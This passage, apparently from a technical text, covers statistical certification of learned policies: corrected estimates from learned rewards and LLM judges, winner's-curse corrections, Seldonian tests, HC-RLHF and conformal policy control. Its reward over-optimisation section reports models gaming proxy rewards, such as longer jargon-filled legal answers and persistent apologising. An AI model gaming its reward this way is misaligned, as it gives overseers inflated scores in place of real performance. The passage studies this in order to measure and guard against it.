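compared with 1.645 × 0.12/√100 = 0.020 for the labels alone. The correction halves the allowance, and the 100 labels are worth as much as 447 would be without the learned reward.

| Method | Allowance, labels alone | Allowance, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
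| Hoeffding | 0.122 | 0.302 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.120 | 0.234 |
| Betting, half the maximum stake | about 0.04 | about 0.08 |
| Normal approximation | 0.020 | 0.009 |

The bounds in the two middle rows use the variance and are valid at any sample size, but the correction still makes them worse. With 100 labels, the range dominates both bounds because it sets the last term of the empirical Bernstein inequality and limits the stakes in the betting game. The gain in the last row therefore depends on an approximation that can fail when the residuals have a long lower tail.

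Collecting more unlabelled rollouts hardly helps. Even with unlimited rollouts, the normal allowance would fall only from 0.0093 to 0.0082, because most of the allowance comes from the 100 residuals.

### Choosing how much to trust the learned reward

The basic estimate takes the learned reward at full weight, which adds noise if the reward is poor. If F and G have equal spread and N is very large, a correlation below 0.5 makes the corrected estimate less precise than the labels alone. A weight λ can prevent this:

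T = λ × (mean of F over the unlabelled rollouts) + (mean of G − λF over the labelled rollouts).

As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) points out, this is unbiased for any fixed λ. At λ = 0 it uses only the labels. The best weight is Cov(G, F)/((1 + n/N)Var(F)). In the example the correlation ρ is 0.91, so λ is 0.87 and the effective number of labels,

n / (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)),

rises from 447 to about 486.

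In practice, the team has to estimate λ from its labels. The best-known version, PPI++, uses the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate. Its inventors proved that, with enough labels, its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails with few labels. If F and G are normally distributed and N is very large, PPI++ helps only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. When the correlation is lower, the error in λ adds more variance than the learned scores remove.

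Reusing the labels also makes the intervals too narrow. The usual variance estimate for PPI++ is never higher than the estimate for labels alone, even when the true variance of PPI++ is higher. On a protein-structure dataset where predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.81, PPI++ intervals from 20 labels contained the true mean only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

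Mani and colleagues also analyse a cross-fitted version, in which each half of the labels sets the weight for the other half. It is unbiased and had better coverage, but its correlation threshold for 20 labels is higher, at 0.35. A team can avoid the problem by fixing λ in advance from earlier data.

### Robots in simulation and reality

In robotics, a simulator can replace the learned reward, with real trials as the true labels. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, runs a policy on the same objects in simulation and in the real world, and then on many more objects in simulation only. Each real trial gets a score between 0 and 1 for partial or complete success.

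SureSim replaces the two separate bounds with a single betting game over all n + N objects. An object tested only in simulation contributes F, and one tested in both settings contributes F + (G − F)(n + N)/n. The average of these values is the corrected estimate. The error rate no longer has to be divided between two bounds, and the interval is valid at any sample size.

The experiments used 90% intervals and 60 paired objects at a time, drawn from about 120 mostly toy kitchen items. The experimenters tested whether the first policy, which had learned to put a tomato on a plate, could handle other objects. The second policy, π₀, was a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. They tested it on one set of starting positions where simulation was moderately informative and on another where it was not.

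| Policy | Extra simulated objects | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of residuals | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, first set of positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, second set of positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the average interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. In the last row, the policy's average real score was 0.983, so the real scores varied little and the simulator's errors only added noise.

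SureSim gained from 60 real trials, although the betting bounds in the lifting example did not gain from 100 labels. The tomato policy's real scores have a standard deviation of 0.32, so their variance matters more than their range. The lifting returns have a standard deviation of only 0.12. For them, SureSim's single game would need an allowance of about 0.06, compared with 0.04 for the labels alone. With ten times as many lifts of both kinds, SureSim's allowance would be the smaller one, at 0.007 compared with 0.009.

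The guarantee assumes that the paired and extra objects come from the same distribution, but in these experiments the extra ones came from a separate library of 3D models. With the first set of positions, π₀ had an average simulated score of 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. Any part of that gap caused by a difference between the two collections biases the estimate, and the interval doesn't account for it. MetaFine, the evaluation framework in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), avoids this by drawing one pool of environments and picking some at random for real trials.

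*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also combines paired real and simulated tests, using a weight estimated from the data. This reduces the variance, but according to the SureSim paper the resulting interval isn't valid in finite samples. The method puts an estimated variance into Chebyshev's inequality, which requires the true variance or an upper bound on it. In tests on artificial data with 100 pairs, its coverage fell below the stated level as the number of simulations grew, and this happened in the cases where its intervals were narrower than SureSim's. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) also treats the problem as betting, but as an alternative to correcting the simulator's bias.

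### Language models as judges

Developers often evaluate a language model by having another language model, called a judge, score its responses. Each response corresponds to a rollout, and human ratings are the true labels. Many studies check that the judge agrees with people on a sample of responses, then compute their statistics from the judge's scores alone.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice with judges that had various biases. When two systems were equally good, tests on raw judge scores often found a difference. For ratings on a scale, these false positives were most common when judge–human agreement on standard measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. This is likely because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. A judge that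 favours long responses, for example, can agree closely with people on most items and still overrate the wordier system. Tests based on prediction-powered inference kept the false-positive rate near 5%.

Arawjo also found that when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones was 0.4, adding the judge's scores made each human label as useful as about 1.5 human labels alone. When the squared correlation was 0.2, the gain could be as small as 6%.

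Studies with real judges show similar problems:

- *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated win rates for three pairs of models with two judges. When the judge's bias was substantial, 90% intervals from raw scores never contained the true rate. Corrected intervals had the intended coverage.
- *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate occupational tasks, found that correcting weak judges at full weight made the standard deviation up to 1.8 times that of the human labels alone. With an estimated weight the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.02, so the judges were nearly worthless for this purpose.
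- *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models with labels on 5% of the items. Coverage was 0.889, 0.947 and 0.895 on three benchmarks, but the uncertainty range of each figure extends to 1.

If outcomes are only pass or fail, the team can correct for the judge's error rates instead. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones. If the true success rate is θ, the judge's expected pass rate is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), so an observed pass rate of 0.72 implies θ = 0.42/0.6 = 0.70. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives intervals that also account for errors in the estimated 90% and 70%. With unlimited judged responses, the width of these intervals depends only on the human labels. The paper therefore suggests labelling about 10 good and 10 bad responses first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels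 between the two types.

### Labels from another policy

Labels on the behaviour policy's rollouts measure the learned reward's error for that policy, which may differ considerably from its error for the evaluation policy. Suppose the learned reward is accurate for slow lifts but overvalues fast ones by 0.27. If the clinicians score only slow lifts, the residuals average zero, and the correction leaves a fast policy's estimate at 0.72 although its true expected return is 0.45.

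In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use labels on one policy's responses to fit a function that converts judge scores into predicted labels. For each new policy, they label a small sample of responses and test whether the mean residual is zero. If it isn't, they refit the function or decline to report the policy's absolute value.

They tested the method on 4,961 prompts with five policies, one of which was deliberately unhelpful. The fitted function worked for the ordinary policies but overvalued the unhelpful one by 0.31, and the test detected this. Over 50 repetitions, 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value, while corrected bootstrap intervals contained it about 95% of the time. That bootstrap coverage was observed in experiments and is not guaranteed for finite samples.

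Passing such a test is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 30 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.3, a test at the 5% level would detect an overvaluation of 0.10 only about 45% of the time. For a certificate, using the new policy's labels as residuals in T is safer because their uncertainty then enters the bound.

### Labels chosen by the learned score

A team with few labels will bias the correction if it uses them only on particular rollouts, such as those with suspiciously low or high scores. Suppose the learned reward overvalues the top-scoring 20% of lifts by 0.3 and is accurate for the rest, for an average error of 0.06. If the team labeled only low-scoring lifts, it would find no error, and T would be 0.06 too high. If it labeled only the top 20%, T would be 0.24 too low, so a lower bound would still be valid but very loose.

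Selective labelling is safe if the choice is random with known probabilities. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) divides each residual by the probability p with which its rollout was labelled. Each rollout then contributes F + (G − F)/p if labelled and F if not, which has the right expected value as long as p is never zero. In the example, the team could label each top-scoring lift with probability 20% and every other lift with probability 1.25%. From 2,000 lifts, it would expect to label 80 top-scoring lifts and 20 others. The top-scoring residuals would contribute 80 × (−0.3/0.2)/2,000 = −0.06, which is the correct adjustment. Small probabilities have the same drawback as large importance weights, because each residual from the other 20 lifts counts 80 times.

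That paper's main results are asymptotic, but it also gives a finite-sample version based on betting. This version lets the team retrain the learned reward as labels arrive, provided they fix the reward and labelling probability for each rollout before seeing its label. In a test on survey data, its intervals were wider than necessary but narrower than those from labels alone.

Without such a sequential scheme, the team has to develop its reward model or judge on separate data. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with the true labels makes the residuals on those labels look too small.

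### Noisy and biased labellers

Random errors in the labels leave T unbiased if they average zero, but they widen the interval. If each clinician's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the residuals rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the normal allowance rises from 0.009 to 0.019. The allowance for labels alone rises to 0.026, so the correction now reduces the allowance by about a quarter rather than half.

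A bias shared by all the clinicians is more serious. If they all score lifts 0.05 too high, T is 0.05 too high however many lifts they score, and the team can't detect the error from the residuals. The team would have to use other evidence to put an upper limit on the bias, then subtract that limit from the lower bound. The same caution applies when a stronger model provides the labels. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 for theirs, so they tested how well their intervals capture GPT-5's average rating, not people's.

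### Very few labels

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system, and his software reports no corrected statistics below 15. Such minimums help with ordinary variation but not with rare failures. Suppose the learned reward gives the usual 0.72 to the 2% of lifts on which the earlier policy returns 0. Even with 100 labels, there is a 13% chance that none of them is for a failed lift. If that happens, all the residuals are close to zero, and the normal lower bound is almost 0.72, which is above the true expected return of 0.706.

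Perfect agreement between the learned and true scores is therefore not evidence of a perfect reward. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial labels in that case, one slightly above the predicted score and one slightly below, to keep the estimated variance above zero. These labels would barely widen the interval in the lifting example, where the missing residuals are as large as −0.72. Hoeffding's inequality and the betting method remain valid here because they allow for residuals as low as −1, but for the same reason they need more labels before the correction helps.

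## Certifying a policy that was optimised against the learned reward

Most of the bounds so far take the evaluation policy as given, but a team usually finds that policy by searching for one with a high learned return. The best test results from such a search are probably partly due to luck. Fresh rollouts solve this problem, but they don't stop optimisation from moving the policy towards trajectories that the learned reward overvalues.

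### The best of many test results

Suppose the team trains 100 equally good policies and tests each on 30 rollouts. The standard error of each mean return is 0.022. The largest of 100 independent normal errors averages 2.5 standard errors, so the highest mean overestimates that policy's expected return by about 0.055 on average, an effect called the winner's curse. A 95% lower bound based on Student's t is only 0.037 below the mean. If the team computes this bound for every policy and reports the highest, the reported bound is too high with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

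One remedy is the union bound. If each of the 100 bounds has an error probability of 0.0005, they all hold at once with 95% confidence, and the team can choose any policy. This raises the t allowance from 0.037 to 0.080 and Hoeffding's from 0.223 to 0.356.

The team needs less caution than this if one policy is clearly the best, because luck then hardly affects the choice. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) describes a correction that first finds the policies that could plausibly be best and then corrects only for those. With a clear winner, the interval approaches its ordinary length. The "zoom correction" in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) also adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between the candidates.

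The simplest remedy is to run the winner another 30 times and ignore its earlier results. This brings the allowance back to 0.037 and increases the number of rollouts by 1%. It also works when training has compared too many policies to count, as happens with a neural network.

Fresh rollouts do not correct the bias from selecting on reward-model error. Suppose the learned reward adds an independent normal error to the estimated return of each of the 100 policies, with a standard deviation of 0.051, which corresponds to the earlier allowance of 0.10. The highest measured return is then 0.14 too high on average. Fresh rollouts reduce this excess only to about 0.12, because the learned reward makes the same error on the new rollouts. The allowance of 0.10 had 97.5% confidence for a policy fixed in advance, but it is smaller than the average error that remains for the selected policy.

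The earlier bounds from a confidence set or a posterior already account for the policy having been optimised against the learned reward, provided that their assumptions about the reward and people's choices are right.

### Small average errors and large losses

A learned reward can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. The earlier learned reward is accurate for slow lifts but overvalues fast ones by 0.27. If fast lifts make up 1% of the trajectories that people compared, its average error on that data is only 0.0027. But fast lifts score well under this reward, so optimisation produces a policy that performs only fast lifts, with a learned return of 0.72 and a true return of 0.45. In general, the average error can grow by a factor as large as the largest importance weight between the new policy and the training data, which is 100 here.

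Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that neither unlimited data nor data splitting prevents a model from overestimating the outcome of a decision optimised against it. In their example, a decision-maker picks a dose between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in proportion to the dose up to some point near 1, then falls steeply to zero. If the peak is at a dose of 0.99, with an outcome of 1, a straight line through the origin fitted to unlimited noise-free data from random doses has a slope of 0.995 and a root-mean-square error of 0.058. The line predicts the best outcome, 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. A second line fitted to separate data gives the same prediction, so evaluating the choice with an independent model does not expose the error.

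The line fails because no straight line matches the true outcomes, but a more flexible model is not necessarily safe. Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which the model family can match the true outcomes, but regularisation causes error by pulling estimates towards zero where data are sparse.

They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise expected employment above that of a random one. Standard methods, which evaluate an assignment with a predictive model, still estimated gains of about 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75% with such methods. Those gains were not necessarily false, since one of the research groups responded to the critique by establishing gains with estimates that do not depend on a predictive model.

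### Reward over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of optimisation pressure in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the pressure by the KL divergence K, the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original one. For best-of-N sampling, K is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 for N = 100. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward at first rose in proportion to √K and then fell.

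Aouad and colleagues add the number of preference comparisons, M, to this law. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain over the original policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit resembles the 100-policy calculation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, a policy has no information about the others, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln m). They conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM), since optimising harder than that risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

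The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold reward each proxy reached at any N was linear in √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when M rises 500-fold. The exact shape is less certain, because √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy and ln M explained 99.0%, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy preferences. Either way, the law limits how much a policy can gain but gives no lower bound on a particular policy's true return.

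Recent studies report large losses outside this setting too. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a language model on legal questions raised its proxy reward but cut its accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 0.43. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got four right that it had previously missed. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a set of 84 examples had already fallen from 0.50 to 0.33 between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09.

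*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained with a visual reward model, task success rose while one kind of failure became more common, which a check on average success would not detect.

Optimising a policy against a learned reward does not always lower its true return. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimisation cannot exploit a constant error, because such an error leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The damage depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that optimisation can reach.

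Teams can reduce the damage by retraining the reward model on feedback about the current policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

Another common defence is an ensemble of reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Shared errors are one reason to expect this. Suppose each model's error for a policy is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.04 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.03. A single model then overstates the return of the highest-scoring of 100 equally good policies by 0.125 on average. Averaging five models reduces this to 0.106, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.100. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement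 doesn't correct the shared part either, because it is the same in every model.

### Choosing on one data set and testing on another

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turn the fresh test into a general design for learning algorithms. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

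Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm produces from D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with positive values unacceptable. The user chooses g and δ. For the lifting robot, g could be 0.5 minus the policy's true expected return. The probability is over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the search for a policy, with new data each time.

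A common way to build such an algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data into a selection set and a safety set.
2. Use the selection set to find a candidate, by any method.
3. Compute a 1 − δ upper bound on the candidate's g from the safety set. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The team can search as aggressively as it likes because the search doesn't use the safety set, so an unacceptable candidate still passes with probability at most δ. Returning no solution counts as acceptable, since the team can then keep its current policy.

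Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A new policy was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 independent trials, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. It found improvements with three to six months of data. The test scored policies on the simulated patient's actual blood sugar, so the bound did not have to account for reward-model error.

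The guarantee covers one test. If a policy fails and the team trains and tests another, there is another chance that a bad policy passes. With δ = 0.05 and ten policies just below the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 40%, even if each test uses fresh data. The team can avoid this by dividing δ among the tests it may run. If the team reuses the same safety set, later candidates also depend on that set, because the team has learned something from each failure.

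### High-confidence constraints on a learned cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses two sets of human comparisons between pairs of responses. People chose the more helpful response in the first set and the more harmful one in the second. HC-RLHF fits a reward model to the first set and a cost model C to the second, both with the Bradley–Terry model. It aims to maximise the learned reward while keeping the expected learned cost at or below a threshold τ.

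During training, the method makes the constraint stricter than necessary:

(mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ,

where K is now a safety factor rather than a divergence:

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m.

B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of prompts in the safety set, and t_B and t_m are the corresponding quantiles of Student's t. With 4,000 safety prompts, δ = 0.1 and a batch of 128, K would be about 0.50. In the safety test, the policy generates responses to these held-out prompts and the cost model scores them. The t upper bound on their mean cost is only 0.02 standard deviations above the mean, so a policy that satisfies the training constraint has a wide margin in the test.

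To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training sets of 1,000 examples resampled from their data, τ = 0 and a permitted failure rate of δ = 0.1. None failed. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe policy, and the result would have been the same without it.

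Their other experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the mean cost without a safety margin. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran only one trial per threshold, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. The published pseudocode compares the cost bound with zero instead of the threshold τ, so it matches the theorem only when τ = 0.

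### From learned cost to true harm

By the theorem behind HC-RLHF, the returned policy's expected learned cost is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the sample mean of the costs is normally distributed. The proof can treat each score C(x, y) as an unbiased measurement of the quantity to be bounded because g is defined using C itself. The theorem therefore covers sampling error but not the cost model's error. The extra margin in training doesn't cover the model's error either, because the margin depends on how much the learned cost varies between responses, not on how uncertain the cost model is.

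The threshold has another problem, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of a cost or a return. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms and use only the comparisons, so nothing in the preference data makes a cost of zero mean "harmless".

A language model also judged responses to 100 test prompts, which gives evidence that doesn't come from the cost model. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. A sign test on the 75 prompts that weren't ties gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is moderate evidence that HC-RLHF is less harmful than Safe RLHF, but it doesn't show that either is safe enough.

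A bound on true harm could use the same procedure with one of two changes:

- People label the final candidate's responses to the safety prompts, and the team applies the test to those labels. If they find no harm in 300 randomly sampled responses, the exact 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1%.
- The team keeps the learned scores but adds an allowance for the cost model's error, with its own share of δ. The allowance must hold for the policy that training has selected. The corrected estimate of the previous section provides one if the true labels come from that policy.

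Labels from before the optimisation can miss the error, as can labels from any policy other than the one being certified. In the fast-lift example, 100 random trajectories from the original data have a 37% chance of containing no fast lift.

### Conformal policy control

Instead of accepting or rejecting an optimised policy, a team could deploy a compromise between it and a policy known to be safe. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose how far to go by using data from the safe policy. Let π₀ be the safe policy and π the optimised one. The deployed policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

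the smaller of π(a|x) and βπ₀(a|x).

As β increases, the deployed policy moves from the safe policy to the optimised one. Suppose the safe policy uses a slow lift 90% of the time and a fast lift 10%, while the optimised policy uses the fast lift 95% of the time. At β = 0.4, the two terms are 0.05 for the slow lift and 0.04 for the fast one, so the deployed policy uses the fast lift 0.04/0.09 ≈ 44% of the time. If slow lifts injure 1% of patients and fast lifts 10%, the injury rate is 5%.

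The team doesn't know these rates in advance, so it estimates them from past lifts whose losses it has observed. Starting with the smallest β, the method reweights the losses to match each compromise policy and checks that

w_new B + Σ wᵢℓᵢ ≤ α.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of past lift i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the accepted average loss. The weights sum to 1, and w_new is the largest weight the next lift could have. The method stops at the last β before the condition first fails. In the example, with α = 0.05 and 100 past lifts from the safe policy, the term for the next lift would be about 0.043 at β = 0.4, so β would have to be smaller. With 1,000 lifts, the term is only 0.004.

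Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one data point changed. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069. The loss in this bound is the observed one, so no cost model enters the guarantee if the observations are accurate. The same theorem can cover returns. If the loss is 1 minus the true return and α is 0.5, the expected true return is at least 0.5 − 0.5ε. But the theorem assumes that π₀ already meets the target, so it can't certify a first policy from nothing.

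The guarantee also bounds only the average loss over possible calibration data sets, not the chosen policy's expected loss with confidence 1 − δ. If ε is negligible and the average loss is at most 0.05, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 10% of data sets lead to a policy with an expected loss of 0.5 or more. By the same inequality, the team would have to set α at 0.0025 to conclude with 95% confidence that the expected loss is below 0.05. The exact weights take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations, which the theorem does not cover.

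In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a biological design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design constraints. The method kept that share near the chosen α. Moderate control also slightly improved the best designs, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible sequences.

### Certified safety curation

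*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies a policy's training data instead of the policy itself. The method starts with logged trajectories, some of which exceed a cost budget, and pairs of short clips labelled by which clip is safer. It trains a model on these comparisons, uses the model to score every trajectory, and trains a policy to imitate the trajectories that score above a cut-off. It chooses the cut-off using 200 randomly sampled trajectories, each labelled by whether it exceeded the budget. The method guarantees a probability of at most δ that it certifies a selection in which more than a fraction α of the trajectories are unsafe.

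The method tests the strictest cut-off first, which keeps the top 15% of trajectories, and then moves to looser ones until a test fails. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%. With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the first test passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If the true unsafe fraction is 15%, below the 25% limit, the test passes only about half the time. When the first test fails, the method returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

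The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on 12 of 15 simulated control tasks, but the method certified the training data on only four. One reason is that a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 is labelled fully unsafe, so a selection can fail the test and still produce a safe policy.

The opposite also happened on a task called Swimmer, where 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, within the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even a baseline that imitated only trajectories within budget produced policies that exceeded the budget on three of the 15 tasks. Imitation is imperfect, and small errors can lead the policy to states that are not in the training data.

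The effect of the selected data also depends on the learning method. When Haroon and Fleming trained a stronger method on selections from the four certified tasks, all 36 runs stayed within budget. With a looser limit of α = 0.40, the same method exceeded the budget on at least one selection for every navigation task. The method optimises for high returns, and the high-return trajectories were often the unsafe ones.

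They tested the certificate by redrawing the 200 labels 2,000 times for each task and random seed, and repeated this with other sample sizes. The method never issued false certificates in more than 7.8% of draws, below the permitted 10% (δ). But δ limits the share of all draws that produce a false certificate, not the share of certificates that are false. On the Ant task, the method certified a selection in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false.

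The same distinction applies to tests of policies. Suppose 99% of a team's candidate policies are just below the threshold, and a test with δ = 0.05 passes 5% of those and 90% of the rest. Then about 85% of the policies that pass are below the threshold, even though the test meets its guarantee.

The table sets out what each guarantee covers, with a fresh test on true returns for comparison.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Source of the scores | Form of the guarantee |
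|---|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF | Expected learned cost of the returned policy | Cost model | Fails with probability at most δ, if the sample mean is normal |
| Conformal policy control | Expected loss of the deployed policy | Observed losses | Holds on average over data sets, with an added stability term |
| Certified safety curation | Unsafe fraction of the training data | Labels on 200 logged trajectories | False certificate with probability at most δ |
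| Fresh test with true labels | Expected true return of the chosen policy | Labels on the policy's own rollouts | Fails with probability at most δ, if the sampling bound is valid |

Certifying the training data needs no rollouts of the new policy, which helps when even a trial run could be dangerous. A team that can run the finished policy can bound the policy's expected cost directly. Haroon and Fleming did this with an empirical Bernstein bound, which certified ten of the 15 policies in every repetition of training.
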